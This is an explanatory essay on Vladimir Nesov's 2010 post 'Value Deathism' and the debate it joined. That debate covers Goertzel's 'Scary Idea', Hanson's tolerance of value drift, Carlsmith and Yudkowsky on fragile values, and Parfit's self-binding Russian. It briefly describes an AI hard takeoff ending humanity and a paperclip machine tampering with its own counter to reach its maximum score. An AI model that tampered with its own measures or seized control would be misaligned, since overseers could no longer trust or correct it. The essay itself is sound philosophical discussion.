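# Nesov's "Value Deathism": is accepting value drift like accepting death?

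## The 2010 post: accepting value drift compared with accepting death

*Value Deathism* is a three-paragraph post by Vladimir Nesov on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning, artificial intelligence and the long-term future. Nesov argued that being content to let future values drift away from one's own is much like accepting death. In both cases, people think something bad is unavoidable and talk themselves into believing that it is not so bad. *Death*, LessWrong's index of posts on that subject, dates the post to 30 October 2010 and lists 121 comments, many of them objections.

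Value drift here means a change in what agents ultimately care about that their earlier values did not guide or endorse. Ordinary usage is looser, and LessWrong's entry *Value Drift* applies the term to nearly any change in the goals of a person or an AI system. The narrower sense depends on the idea of terminal values, which are the things an agent wants for their own sake. Someone who saves money only to travel, and then finds a way to travel free, may lose all interest in money without any value drift, because travel was the terminal value.

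### The quarrel over the "Scary Idea"

Nesov was replying to two people, whose positions differ more than the post suggests. One was Ben Goertzel, who led OpenCog, an open-source project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with roughly the breadth of human intelligence. On 29 October 2010 he published *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, which the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) also carried. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Goertzel had held the title of Director of Research there while it helped to fund OpenCog, and he was still an adviser. He wrote the essay after people influenced by the institute filled the comments on his blog with warnings that building AGI without a proof of its safety was much the same as killing everyone.

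The "Scary Idea" was his name for that warning. It holds that progress toward advanced AGI, without a design that is provably not dangerous, will very probably bring the human race to an involuntary end. Goertzel complained that he had never seen a clear argument for this, so he assembled one from four claims:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.
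- Human value is complex and fragile, so an AGI with only roughly human values would soon diverge into something with little or no respect for them.
- A "hard takeoff", in which an AGI repeatedly improves itself and its intelligence shoots up, is fairly likely once AGI reaches a certain level, and humans could do little to stop it.
- A hard takeoff from anything other than a provably friendly design would very probably produce a system that does not respect humans' right to exist.

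Goertzel found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible but agreed much less with the rest. He wrote that human value "has evolved and morphed over time and will continue to do so" and already takes several forms, and he considered it "fairly robust" rather than fragile.

The economist Robin Hanson discussed the essay in a blog post, *Goertzel on Friendly AI*, which Nesov quotes. Hanson doubted that one unnoticed machine could take over the world within a month, but he expected most future intelligence to run on machines. He thought it "inevitable" that uncontrolled evolution in a competitive world would produce creatures whose values differ from ours and who behave in ways we dislike. Still, he called this outcome "ok (if not ideal)", comparing it to how our values have diverged from our ancestors', and he thought the political measures needed to prevent it would be worse.

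Nesov's charge of "value deathism" fits Hanson far better than Goertzel, because Hanson expected a result we would dislike and was prepared to live with it, while Goertzel doubted that changing values would do much harm.

### The argument in steps

Nesov begins with deathism, a critical name for the view that death is acceptable or even good. On his account, people strongly believe that death is almost impossible to avoid, but they do not want it. They relieve this conflict by persuading themselves either that death is an illusion, as in beliefs about an afterlife, or that it is desirable, which Nesov calls "deathism proper". Nesov objects that whether anyone can escape death has no bearing on whether death is bad.

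In his next paragraph, Nesov argues that if the values of future agents change, suddenly or gradually, the future will not be optimized for the values we hold now, and it will not be "anywhere as good as it could've been otherwise". He adds that people see a sudden change as morally serious but can easily accept a gradual one as "business as usual", though the end result is the same. In the last paragraph, he writes that the loss may be impossible to avert but is still "NOT OK", and he urges people to have the courage to admit that it is real.

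Written out with its unstated assumptions, the argument runs as follows:

1. A person's terminal values rank whole futures, including the parts that the person will not live to see.
2. Future agents will shape the world according to the values they hold at the time.
3. If those values have drifted, the world they make will rank far lower, by today's values, than the world that agents with today's values would have made.
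4. Gradual drift and sudden drift that end in the same place are equally bad.
5. The difficulty of preventing drift, or even the impossibility of it, does not change how today's values rank the two futures.
6. Drift is therefore a real loss by today's values, whether or not anyone can stop it.

Nesov does not mention death in these numbered steps. He compares two attitudes to a loss, and he does not claim that a person whose values change has died. The comparison might explain why people fail to see the loss, but it cannot show that the loss exists, because people sometimes reach true beliefs through wishful thinking. If the steps fail, Hanson is right to be calm about value drift, even if wishful thinking led him to that view.

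The steps also leave open whether shared values matter in themselves. One commenter under *Value Deathism* asked which matters more, having like-minded successors or seeing one's own values fulfilled. For Nesov's argument, only fulfilment has to matter. Descendants who share our values are a means to it, assuming they will be in charge.

### Two futures and one utility function

Some invented numbers make the structure easier to see. A utility function is a rule that gives each possible world a number, higher for worlds the agent prefers. Suppose there are two possible futures, one in which today's values last and one in which they drift, and suppose the scores come out like this:

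| Invented scores | Preserved future | Drifted future |
|---|---|---|
| By today's values | 100 | 5 |
| By the drifted values | 5 | 100 |

Nesov's argument uses only the top row of the table. The table is symmetrical, so adding its rows together might suggest that nothing is lost overall, because our descendants gain what we lose.

This point came out in an exchange a week and a half later, when red75 (2010), in *What does it mean to optimize future?*, tried to define the "waste" in Nesov's post. (Nesov had borrowed the phrase "astronomical waste", meaning the vast amount of good that goes undone if the universe's resources are never used.) red75 proposed taking the future that is best for the agent whose values drift, scoring it by that agent's values and by those of a version of the agent that had not drifted, and subtracting. In the table, this is the difference between 100 and 5 in the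 drifted future's column.

Matt_Simpson replied that this was the wrong comparison. Writing U for the utility function we have now, he put Nesov's claim as:

U(future in which our descendants keep our utility function) >> U(future in which we let theirs drift)

where ">>" means "astronomically more". Both sides use the same U, so the comparison runs along the top row. With the numbers above, the two methods happen to give the same answer, 95, but that is an accident. The scale of a utility function is arbitrary, and multiplying every drifted score by ten would leave the drifted agents' preferences exactly as they were. red75's difference would then jump from 95 to 995, while Matt_Simpson's would stay at 95. Only his version measures anything.

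It also shows how much the argument depends on the ">>". If "optimized" means "as high as possible by today's values", then by definition a future optimized for other values cannot score higher. But the definition doesn't determine how much lower it will score. The drifted future could score 5 or 97 out of 100, and a sensible person might well accept a loss of three points. Goertzel's remark that human value is robust amounts to a bet that the score would be high. Nesov asserts that it would be low but does not argue for this in his three paragraphs.

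red75 had a further doubt, about whether "optimal" has a clear meaning at all. Imagine a fully deterministic world and an agent that knows everything about it and has unlimited time to think. The agent's values assign a number to each state of the world. Which sequence of states is the best one? It turns out to depend on how the agent searches. A greedy agent, which takes the best available next step every time, will generally follow a different path from one that examines every path before moving. Even exhaustive search does not settle the matter. red75 took the example of a machine that values paperclips up to a limit of fifty. If it picks the shortest route to the maximum score, it makes fifty paperclips as fast as it can, or tampers with its own counter if that is quicker, and then shuts down. If it picks the longest route, it behaves erratically for a very long time. The values are the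 same in both cases and the histories are nothing alike. (red75 later corrected the model, adding that the example holds if the description of the world includes the agent.)

When Matt_Simpson gave his formula, red75 answered that a future is a sequence of states, not a single state, so U must either rank whole sequences or define what it means to optimize one. The simplest repair is to let U rank whole sequences, and red75 conceded in an edit that such functions have their place. The optimal future is then the highest-ranked reachable sequence. Nesov's argument requires only that one reachable sequence rank far above another, so he does not need to find the optimal one.

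But this repair weakens Nesov's claim that the speed of change makes no difference. If people rank whole histories, they may care about how a change happens as well as its result. They can then rank a slow change, made through persuasion and consent, above a sudden one that ends in exactly the same place. Nesov's claim still holds for people who care only about end results. red75 concluded only that shaping the future well need not mean maximizing a fixed function that we know in advance, and that Nesov might be mistaken about what he himself values.

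### Bad by definition, or bad from here?

A similar disagreement ran through the comments on the post itself. One person objected that being content with drift, at least with honest drift, is a value statement that people really do subscribe to, and that Nesov had no business dismissing it. The reply was a chain of inference: drift means the future is not optimized, so it is worse than it would have been, so it is bad. People believe many crazy things, the reply went on, and this one is "incorrect pretty much by definition". (It added that agents with different or changing preferences could still live in an optimized future without spoiling it, if the original values favoured having them there.)

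Another commenter restated the chain of reasoning to specify which values were meant. In this version, drift leaves the future unoptimized by the original values and closer to the new ones, so it is bad according to the original values and better according to the new ones. The commenter argued that anyone who calls a future "optimized" without saying by which values is mistaking a feature of their own mind for a feature of the world.

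The correction is fair, but Nesov's argument still holds. "Bad from the original viewpoint" is the top row of the table, and someone deciding today what to do about the future can use only that row, because the new viewpoint belongs to agents who do not exist yet and may never exist. Matt_Simpson made the same point when he wrote that your current utility function is, by definition, everything you care about right now.

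The appeal to definition fails for a different reason. It assumes that the person's present values give the drifted future a low score, which the objector had denied. Suppose someone wants later generations to decide for themselves what to care about, and wants this for its own sake. Then the freedom of those generations is part of what the top row measures, and the drifted future might score 60, or 110. No definition can show that this person is wrong. One can ask whether they have really pictured the worlds that drift might produce, and whether they would still approve, but that is a question about what they want. Another commenter under *Value Deathism* pointed out that "not ok" and "business as usual" are both value judgments, and that Nesov had given no reason for calling only one of them courageous and rational.

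### Whether the comparison with death holds

Some readers agreed that drift was a loss but disliked the title. One of them proposed "Value Loss Escapism" instead and called the likeness to deathism superficial, doubting that the same thought processes lie behind both attitudes. They wrote that almost anyone who tries to think about the ethics of AI will be confused for a long time, whereas the question of whether death is good is not confusing. They suspected that Goertzel and Hanson were picturing something like the way views are ordinarily refined in a society of broadly similar human brains, and had not realized that a powerful mind might care about something else entirely.

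That diagnosis calls for a different remedy. Nesov recommends courage, which a person who is rationalizing needs, but a person who is confused needs a better explanation. Neither Nesov nor the commenter offered any evidence about what anyone was thinking. Hanson's text does fit Nesov's pattern on its surface, since within a few sentences he calls the outcome inevitable, says we will dislike it, and pronounces it acceptable. Goertzel's does not, because he never grants that there is much to dislike. A third reader wondered whether calling people "deathist" mainly helps to motivate opposition to their views.

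Years later, a commenter under *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* used a milder version of the analogy. They wrote that failing to notice that value drift is a problem would be an oversight like failing to notice that ageing is one, even if a superintelligence might eventually fix both. This version leaves out the psychology and compares the two only as slow changes that people take for granted. Another commenter there explained Hanson's case for tolerating some drift, which is that humans don't know their own values well enough to apply them in very unfamiliar circumstances. That commenter disagreed with him and hoped that people could first learn to judge which directions of drift are desirable and only then allow much of it.

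Another difficulty is that if death ends all of a person's experience, that person may have no reason to care what happens afterwards. One participant in the 2010 thread expected no experience after death, so they left facts about that time out of their calculations and compared the people of the future to fictional characters. In reply, a commenter under Nesov's post asked whether anyone would accept $1000 a year for life on condition that their family be tortured a minute after they die, and was sure that nobody would agree.

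Almost nobody would accept the $1000. Adding a pill that makes them forget the bargain does not make it much more attractive, so they are not refusing only because the knowledge would spoil their remaining years. People care about things they will never experience, as the argument requires. But the case involves loved ones, extreme pain and a delay of one minute. Someone could refuse the money and still care very little about what strangers will value in ten thousand years. To extend the argument from family to the whole future, Nesov needs to show that concern does not fade with distance, and the $1000 case cannot show that.

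The remaining objections concern feasibility. One commenter denied that "is it avoidable?" and "is it bad?" are separate questions, arguing that what is possible bears directly on what you ought to desire. The commenter's example was someone whose terminal value is to square the circle, which means constructing a square with the same area as a given circle using only a straightedge and compass. Mathematicians proved in the nineteenth century that this is impossible. According to the commenter, a person who learns this should stop trying and also stop wanting to do it.

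Nesov can agree that we should stop trying to square the circle. But wanting to square it is a special case, because no possible world contains a squared circle. A utility function ranks possible worlds, so once we learn this, the desire gives it nothing to rank. A future that keeps today's values may be extremely hard to reach, or unreachable in practice, but we can describe it without contradiction and prefer it to the alternatives. Similarly, parents whose child has an incurable disease may reasonably stop searching for a cure without concluding that the disease is good.

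Still, letting go of a hopeless wish has some merit, since holding on to it hurts. Another commenter made this point using the site's terms "map", meaning a person's picture of the world, and "territory", meaning the world itself. Being OK is a feature of the map, they wrote, and people who cannot reach that state by changing the territory will reach it by altering the map directly. Preferences, by contrast, are an ordering of outcomes, and futures with our values in them still rank high. On this view a person can be at peace with value drift and also judge it a great loss, two attitudes that Nesov's capitalized "NOT OK" conflates.

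The most pointed objection was a joke. "How about ruler-of-the-universe deathism?" a commenter asked. They said it would be wonderful to be the undisputed ruler of the universe, but they thought it unlikely, did not try for it, and believed that trying would be counter-productive. They asked whether that was defeatist too. The commenter plainly has not rationalized anything, because they still rank ruling the universe as the best outcome and have merely declined to pursue it. Their position is consistent with every numbered step above, but it conflicts with Nesov's closing call not to "lose the battle before it's done", where he assumes that anyone who admits the loss will want to fight it. Whether to fight also depends on the chance of success, what the attempt would require, and what else one could do with the effort. People accept some risk of death to explore space, for example, without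 anyone concluding that they think death is good.

Hanson's position looks much more like the joke than like deathism. He grants that the outcome is not ideal, but objects to the measures needed to prevent it. An opponent can dispute how serious the drawbacks of those measures are, but a person who weighs a loss against the drawbacks of preventing it has already admitted that the loss is real. Only his reminder that our own values have departed from our ancestors' suggests that the loss might not count for much.

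## Descendants who differ from us as we differ from our ancestors

Hanson's reminder about our ancestors is an argument from equal treatment. Our values differ greatly from those of people who lived two thousand years ago, and few of us regret it, so it seems odd to be upset if our descendants' values differ as much from ours. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrased several later conversations in which Hanson developed the point. In one of them, Hanson said that since ancient times people have stopped worshipping the old gods and honouring their family lineages, and that they now talk back to authority and put romance ahead of duty to family.

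Hanson sometimes treats the comparison as a matter of fairness. When the AI researcher Katja Grace asked whether we should try to reduce the risk that our descendants forget everything we care about, he replied, in Lantz's paraphrase, that our ancestors took that risk with us, and that preventing it seemed neither feasible nor fair. Nesov's argument can accommodate this, since fairness to later generations can be one of today's values. The comparison is a stronger objection if it is evidence that future changes in values will probably be small enough to tolerate, as past ones were.

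### Which values have changed

Under Nesov's post, one commenter pointed out that "our values" might mean the values of modern, educated Westerners, as opposed to those of Confucius or medieval Islam. The phrase might also mean a core common to all civilizations so far, such as the belief that you shouldn't stab someone who has just saved your life, or that it would be a shame to exterminate humanity and pave the universe with paperclips. The commenter thought that Goertzel and Hanson meant Western values when they called change acceptable, and that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute researcher whose ideas lay behind the "Scary Idea", mostly meant the common core.

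If that is right, the ancestor comparison supports much less than it seems to. Many societies have replaced their local values and carried on, but no civilization has lost the core, so we can't learn from history how bad that would be. The commenter admitted that both sets of values were too fuzzy to describe precisely, and Hanson doubts that there is much of a core. When Grace suggested that something like experiencing happiness had stayed constant, Hanson answered that the ancients cared little about happiness compared with us, and that the main lesson of anthropology is how much human values can vary.

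Another commenter thought the comparison failed because our values are better than our ancestors', and not only in our own opinion, since we have better information. Many of our ancestors disapproved of lending money at interest, but the commenter believed they would change their minds if they could see how well loans work in the modern economy. On this account, the ancestors wanted people to prosper and treat each other decently, but they were wrong about what lending does. Accepting interest serves what they wanted, so it is a correction and not value drift in the sense used here. The example works less well for someone who condemned interest because God forbade it, since the economic effects of loans have no bearing on that reason.

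A third commenter, much like the reader who preferred the title "Value Loss Escapism", suspected that most people who are relaxed about future values are picturing corrections of this kind. When asked to imagine a machine devoted to paperclips, they tend to picture a quirky, clever human who loves paperclips.

That is not why Hanson is relaxed, because he thinks arguments have had little to do with how values changed. He told the writer Zvi Mowshowitz that people's attitudes shift as their world shifts, and that they mostly go along with it. A LessWrong commenter doubted that moral change is mostly progress, arguing that people get their values partly from inborn intuitions, which evolution produced with a good deal of chance, and partly from moral training, which depends on which cultures happened to succeed. People also get values from moral philosophy, the commenter said, but its history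 did not look to the commenter like steady progress toward agreement. The ancestor comparison requires a good deal of past change to have been drift rather than correction, and nobody has measured how much was.

### What the ancestors would say

Most people today are glad that the ancient Greeks didn't manage to fix the values of all later generations. In *Does AI Risk "Other" the AIs?* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained that this gladness proves very little, because almost any creature is glad that the process that made it didn't make a creature with different values instead. If our carelessness leads to a future full of beings who want to maximize suffering, they too will be glad that we didn't interfere.

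Carlsmith proposed asking instead whether the Greeks would be glad, after reflection, that they had not made our values more Greek. The traditional answer is yes. If we explained to Aristotle why slavery is wrong, he would come to agree, so preventing abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. But Hanson can't use this answer, because he denies that reason caused much of the change in values. If the Greeks would still be horrified by us after full reflection, and we take them as our model, we should expect to be horrified by our descendants. Carlsmith did not see why that should be reassuring.

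So the comparison fails if we judge past change from the viewpoint of the people it produced, and taking their ancestors' viewpoint instead gives Hanson the wrong result. A better way to use history, which came up when Hanson talked to Mowshowitz, is to judge earlier societies by our own values. Mowshowitz said he would be mostly fine, though not very happy, with a galaxy-wide civilization that had the values of China in 2000 BC, and that the same went for most past human civilizations. Hanson asked whether, if most random pasts have positive value, we should expect most random futures to have it too.

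This version scores everything by today's values, as Nesov requires, and it suggests that a gap of four thousand years need not lower the score from 100 to 5. Mowshowitz, however, drew a narrower conclusion. He thought past societies score well because of specific features of biological humans, which future agents might lack.

### How far drift could go

Nesov's argument needs the drifted future to be far worse than the preserved one. The usual support for this is Yudkowsky's 2009 argument that value is fragile. He held that human value has many parts, and that losing just one of them, for at least some of the parts, would remove nearly everything worthwhile from the future. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's line "A single blow and all value shatters" in a later essay.

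Yudkowsky's main example was boredom. A mind with almost all of our values except the desire to avoid repetition might find the best experience available and replay it forever. Yudkowsky argued that an intelligent mind need not dislike repetition, because trying new things to find better ones eventually stops being useful. Someone staying in a city for a month does well to try several restaurants in the first week and then return to the best. A mind that only wants the highest total value will explore for as long as exploring raises that total, and then repeat its best discovery. Humans want novelty for its own sake, which he considered a peculiarity of how we evolved.

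He gave other examples too. A mind might value the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend, but not care whether it had really done so, and spend eternity having the feelings. Or it might make real discoveries without being conscious, so that nobody enjoyed them. (He was not sure that this was possible.)

Carlsmith gave a more general reason to expect fragility. Suppose two sets of values agree about ordinary situations, and a very powerful agent with one of these sets searches through every possible arrangement of the world for the one it ranks highest. The winner will probably be unlike anything in ordinary experience, so the earlier agreement is no evidence that the other set would also rank it highly. By the other set, it may be no better than a random arrangement of matter, which is worthless to us. Carlsmith did not consider this argument conclusive, because it leaves open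 when and why the agreement breaks down. He also noted Katja Grace's observation that Yudkowsky's examples are particular kinds of small difference, and they don't show that every small difference would be a disaster.

In a 2009 comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Hanson wrote that he had considered all the posts leading up to it and still disagreed. He asked whether Yudkowsky thought the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values. Yudkowsky answered that when we call evolution's path fortunate, we are judging it by the values it gave us. This is a good answer to the suggestion that blind processes tend to produce good values, and Carlsmith later applied the same reasoning to our gladness about the Greeks.

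Other commenters doubted that the argument applies to a competitive world. One agreed that relentlessly pursuing a slightly wrong goal would make the universe dull, but thought that only an agent with an overwhelming and lasting advantage over everyone else could pursue one goal so relentlessly. Wei Dai thought many of our values would survive naturally without such an agent. Someone replied that this is no comfort if the one value that disappears is critical.

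In 2004 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a future in which competition leaves only ceaseless work. Play, humour and idle affection take time, and they have lasted partly because they helped our ancestors survive or attract mates. If they stop providing these advantages, agents who drop them will outcompete agents who keep them. Eventually, without anyone choosing it, there may be an immensely productive economy in which nobody enjoys anything. Hanson himself reached a similar conclusion in *On Evolved Values* (2021), where he predicted that with enough further evolution our descendants will probably know that they "simply value more descendants". He called this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knew.

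Bostrom's scenario and Hanson's prediction are extrapolations, and enjoyment might turn out to be useful to hard workers. But both describe the future Hanson expected in 2010, shaped by uncontrolled competition, and they suggest that our descendants could differ from us much more than we differ from the Greeks.

### Fear of AI and fear of the future

In April 2023, Hanson argued in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* that our descendants were never going to be "aligned" with us, with or without AI. Human cultures are very plastic and have changed greatly over the last 100,000 years, at rates that roughly track technology and the economy. He expected those rates to rise more than fiftyfold within about a century. If so, people with values very different from ours may arrive soon enough to live alongside us, and they will be more powerful than we are. He asked whether it could matter so much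 that AI descendants come from "metal and math" instead of sex and parenting. Most respondents said that even unaligned humans would share far more of our values than AI would, but Hanson complained that they could not explain much about why.

Hanson (2025) pressed the point again in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a review of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He took the book's core argument to be that training a mind tells you little about what it will want once circumstances change, and that few possible minds are happy or embody anything of value. He objected that this proves too much, because it applies to any descendants changed by selection or training, including human ones. A reply under the post, which Hanson answered as coming from one of the book's authors, argued by analogy that most ways of banging iron together do not produce a working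 engine, and that a knowledgeable designer can alter a working engine successfully but random changes to its blueprint will ruin it.

That reply comes close to accepting Hanson's parity between humans and machines. If random changes ruin the engine, they ruin it whether our descendants are humans or machines, and the remaining question is what to do about it. Carlsmith had already drawn the conclusion that Hanson resists. If ordinary human drift really would produce descendants whose world is worthless to us, even on reflection, then anyone who cares about the future has a reason to exert more control over it, not to worry less about AI.

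Carlsmith added that this control can leave room for changes one would endorse on reflection, so it need not freeze today's opinions. It also need not be brainwashing. If you divert a rolling boulder from a button that would create Sally, who cares only about paperclips, to one that would create Bill, who has ordinary moral principles, you have not tampered with Sally's mind, because she never existed. He still felt some discomfort about choosing who future people will be, and thought Hanson was right to notice it.

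In his next essay, Carlsmith argued that if tiny differences in values are fatal once a powerful agent acts on them, the argument applies to most other humans as well as AIs. Two utilitarians with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure would each regard the other's ideal universe as nearly worthless. Taken to its conclusion, the argument implies that I could trust only my present self, since reading a book might change me by tomorrow. Carlsmith said that Yudkowsky does not believe this, and he thought a great many humans would make a far better future than one full of paperclips. But anyone who agrees has to accept that value can survive some differences, and then has to find out which ones.

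### Asking for time

A commenter on Grace's post *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* took human value drift seriously but still worried about AI. The commenter argued that even if developers make AIs that are aligned in the way humans are aligned with each other, the values of those AIs and the people living with them will drift, and much faster, because AI speeds everything up. The commenter described value drift as misalignment between future and present society, which solving AI alignment would not fix.

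The same commenter set out Hanson's case for tolerating some drift, but wanted people to learn first which directions are desirable. Philosophy, perhaps helped by new technology, might eventually make that possible, and it seemed to the commenter worth spending more than ten of the next billion years trying before letting evolution take its course. The danger is that people never make progress and the delay permanently stifles the future.

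When Grace suggested delay, Hanson answered that it would probably make no difference in the long run. He compared it to people in 1960 thinking about computers for twenty years before building any, to be sure of getting only the kinds they wanted. He said you have to do many things to learn about them. His greater fear was that humanity would coordinate to prevent strange changes, never leave the solar system, and slowly decay.

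The computer example works well for inventions, where people can scrap a bad design, but less well for terminal values, because people who have acquired new values will usually not want the old ones back. Hanson himself wrote in *Old Folks See Culture Change* that experience and further thought can repair damage to our memories or beliefs, but that if our deep values change, "we won't want to change them back".

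### What Hanson now fears

That remark comes from a series of posts in which Hanson warns about cultural drift. He means something different by drift and judges it by a different standard, so he hasn't necessarily changed sides, even though *Fear Change* ends with the words "Beware value change."

His argument, made most fully in *Our Big Oops*, starts from the idea that cultures evolve by natural selection, which requires many separate cultures that often fail. Three hundred years ago there were hundreds of thousands of largely independent peasant cultures. War, famine and disease struck often, and when one culture adopted harmful habits, its neighbours soon replaced it. Since then most of these cultures have merged into a single one led by a world elite. Cultures now hardly ever die, because of peace and wealth, and activists change norms quickly for reasons mostly unrelated to survival.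 Technology still improves because one firm can try a new method and others can see whether it works, but a whole society has to adopt a new norm about marriage or parenthood to test it, and the result is whether that society then grows or shrinks.

Hanson concludes that our shared norms may have been drifting into maladaptation for a long time, and he considers falling fertility the most plausible sign of this. He expects world population and the economy to peak and then decline until small, fertile religious groups such as the Amish, who have been doubling every twenty years, become dominant. He admits that the obvious remedies, reviving poverty, war and disease, would restore selection "at obviously severe costs".

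Hanson therefore objects to change that selection has not tested, and Nesov objects to change that our present values do not endorse. These come apart in both directions:

| | Present values endorse the change | Present values do not endorse it |
|---|---|---|
| **Selection favours it** | Neither has reason to object | Nesov objects |
| **Selection does not favour it** | Hanson objects | Both object |

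If people are persuaded, for reasons they would stand by, to adopt a way of life that leads to fewer children, Hanson would call that drift but Nesov would not. Nesov would consider the future lost if competition gradually produced descendants who cared only about having more descendants, though by the standard of adaptiveness nothing would have gone wrong.

Hanson's position has therefore changed less than his titles suggest. In 2010 he was prepared to accept what uncontrolled evolution in a competitive world would produce, and he now worries that the competition has become too weak. His support for uncontrolled evolution was always qualified. Commenting on the paper *Intelligence Explosion*, Hanson (2012) was wary of the global control needed to stop anyone from creating descendants without officially approved values, but he admitted that "value totalitarianism" deserved consideration.

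In 2010 he treated the gap between our values and our ancestors' as a reason for calm. Now he thinks that the part of the gap that opened in the last few centuries may be a mistake. He has also come to resemble Yudkowsky in one respect, since he writes in *Old Folks See Culture Change* that we should expect most possible cultures to be "harsh and dysfunctional" and that ours is drifting among them without guidance.

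Hanson cares about adaptiveness because lineages without it disappear, so anyone who wants to achieve something through their descendants needs those descendants to last. Nesov can accept this, because today's values cannot shape the future if everyone who holds them dies out. But survival is only a means to what he wants, and a lineage can last a billion years after it has stopped caring about anything its founders hoped it would do.

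## A person who grows up, learns and changes their mind

Values also change within a single life, and few people consider that a disaster. A commenter on Nesov's post wrote, "Azathoth already killed you once, at puberty," using LessWrong's nickname for evolution. The commenter asked whether adults are much worse off for valuing sex, and whether they would get rid of that value if they could.

Hardly any adults would undo puberty, but they judge it by values that puberty gave them, so their contentment proves little. The same is true when we are glad that the Greeks did not fix our values. The child is a better judge. Plenty of nine-year-olds find sex disgusting, yet most of them want to grow up, and they will probably still love their parents and their dog afterwards. By the child's standards the change does little harm, although the child did not choose it. So puberty is a fair counterexample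 to the idea that any unguided change in terminal values is ruinous. But it is an unusually safe change, because every one of our ancestors went through it and later had children.

Another commenter accepted that drift is bad, "literally speaking", but expected their own values to change in response to events and wanted them to. They wanted decisions about the future to be made by people who had seen what it was really like and had thought about it, and asked why dying first should change that.

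### Telling learning from drift

Much of what people call a change of values is a change of belief. In the example of lending at interest, people change their verdict but still judge by the same standard, and Nesov doesn't object to that kind of change. By most people's present values, a future run by people who never learned anything new would be a poor one.

This answer works only if there is a standard to hold fixed. One commenter asked whether, if human values have no "closed form", it would be better for a powerful AI to act on some closed version of them anyway. Values without a closed form can't be written out completely today because they include responses to things people haven't yet observed.

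A participant in the 2010 discussion described a formalism that treats values as something a person has beliefs about. The person spreads probability over propositions of the form

my-value(H, X)

where H is the person's history up to now and X is a preference, meaning an ordering of possible worlds that include the person and their actions. As the history grows longer the probabilities move, as they would for any other belief.

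H1 is the person's history up to today, and H2 continues it for some years. X[H2] is a preference among only those worlds in which the person's life goes the way H2 describes. The person can judge these worlds today, which gives my-value(H1, X[H2]), or after living through those years, which gives my-value(H2, X[H2]). The participant thought the two could differ greatly, mainly because of "computational constraints", as nobody has time to think through every life they might lead.

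Suppose a 20-year-old student thinks there is a 20% chance that, if she had a child, she would rank staying near the child above a career abroad. At 35 she has a child and puts the probability at 95%. If she could have reached 95% at 20, given enough time and information, she has only learned something about herself. If a drug had produced the change, she could have foreseen it at 20 in every detail and still rejected it. This suggests that a gap between earlier and later views is drift if no amount of thought and information beforehand would have closed it.

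The participant cautioned that other people on LessWrong would say a person's real value system is the logic they use to derive these probabilities. On that view, the fixed standard is a rule for turning a history into preferences, and Nesov's argument applies to that rule.

Another participant made a similar distinction and advised people not to say that they expect their values to change. According to this commenter, they mean "value creation", in which they extend their values to new situations under the guidance of higher-level values. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong described a similar process with an example from physics. The concept of energy changed somewhat with relativity, but the new concept is clearly continuous with the old one. When physicists gave up the ether, the substance they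 had thought carried light, their earlier results did not all become wrong, but they had to extend those results into a new framework. Unlike physicists, however, people who extend their values cannot check the result by experiment and can only check it against other values.

A commenter objected in 2010 that people must be able to change their minds about fundamental values, just as they do about fundamental beliefs. If nobody knew how to handle such a change mathematically, the commenter wrote, then somebody should build better mathematics. A defender of the fixed standard can reply that anyone with a reason to revise a value must be appealing to something they care about more, which was the fundamental value all along. That may be true, but nobody is born knowing which of their values are terminal, and people who undergo a moral conversion often cannot name a deeper value that led to it.

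One commenter who defended Nesov's argument defined "our values" as "a fixed idea, which doesn't depend on what happens in the future", including on whether anyone in the future holds those values. On this view, only the outcome matters, not how the world comes to serve something else. A reader replied that this was too abstract to persuade people and suggested pointing to Bostrom's future of endless work.

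### The Russian who bound himself

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) imagined a man who tries to make his values outlast a change of heart. A young nineteenth-century Russian will inherit vast estates in a few years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Then he asks her to promise that she will refuse if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, "I want you to think that I cease to exist". In middle age he asks her to revoke the document and says that he releases her from the promise.

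Nesov compared only people's attitudes to death and to value drift, but Parfit's young Russian says that he would cease to exist if his values changed. Parfit came to this case while studying what makes someone the same person over time. He held that psychological connections are what matter and that they usually weaken over the decades.

Parfit noted that ignoring someone's plea can be justified without appealing to different selves. If I make you promise never to give me cigarettes, you can ignore my begging, because addiction clouds my judgement. But when people of sound mind release us from a promise to them, most of us think we are free of it. Parfit compared this to a general who tells his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later order. If he then orders a retreat, they should retreat. The wife can therefore consider herself bound only if the man she made the promise to is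 in some sense not the man who is asking. Parfit thought she might sincerely see it that way, since she loves the young man she married. He considered the change only partly like death, because a later self lives on, and he admitted that there are no fixed criteria for when a new self begins.

If the later self is someone else, the young man had no right to give away his land. Simon Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, pointed out that Parfit relies on the principle that only the self who received a promise can cancel it, but breaks the principle that nobody can bind a different self by a promise. The wife has also aged, by about twenty years on Beck's estimate. If she is a new self too, her promise no longer binds her. And if her first husband has in effect died, she is his widow, and a document that requires a wife's consent gives her no say. Beck also considered the milder view that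 much of the young man survives, including memories and traits of character, so the older man keeps some of the right to release her from her promise.

Nesov's argument can survive these objections because it holds even if the young Russian and the older man are the same person. The young Russian wants the peasants to have land, and if they don't get it, he has lost what he wanted.

The case shows a drawback of holding values fixed, because the promise covers every change of mind. Suppose the husband had discovered in middle age that the peasants would have to sell the land to moneylenders within a year and would end up poorer. Revoking the document would then serve his old ideals, but his wife's promise would require her to refuse. Parfit made the older man cynical, so in his story revoking the document would betray those ideals, but the young man could not have known in advance which kind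 of change was coming.

### Gandhi's pills

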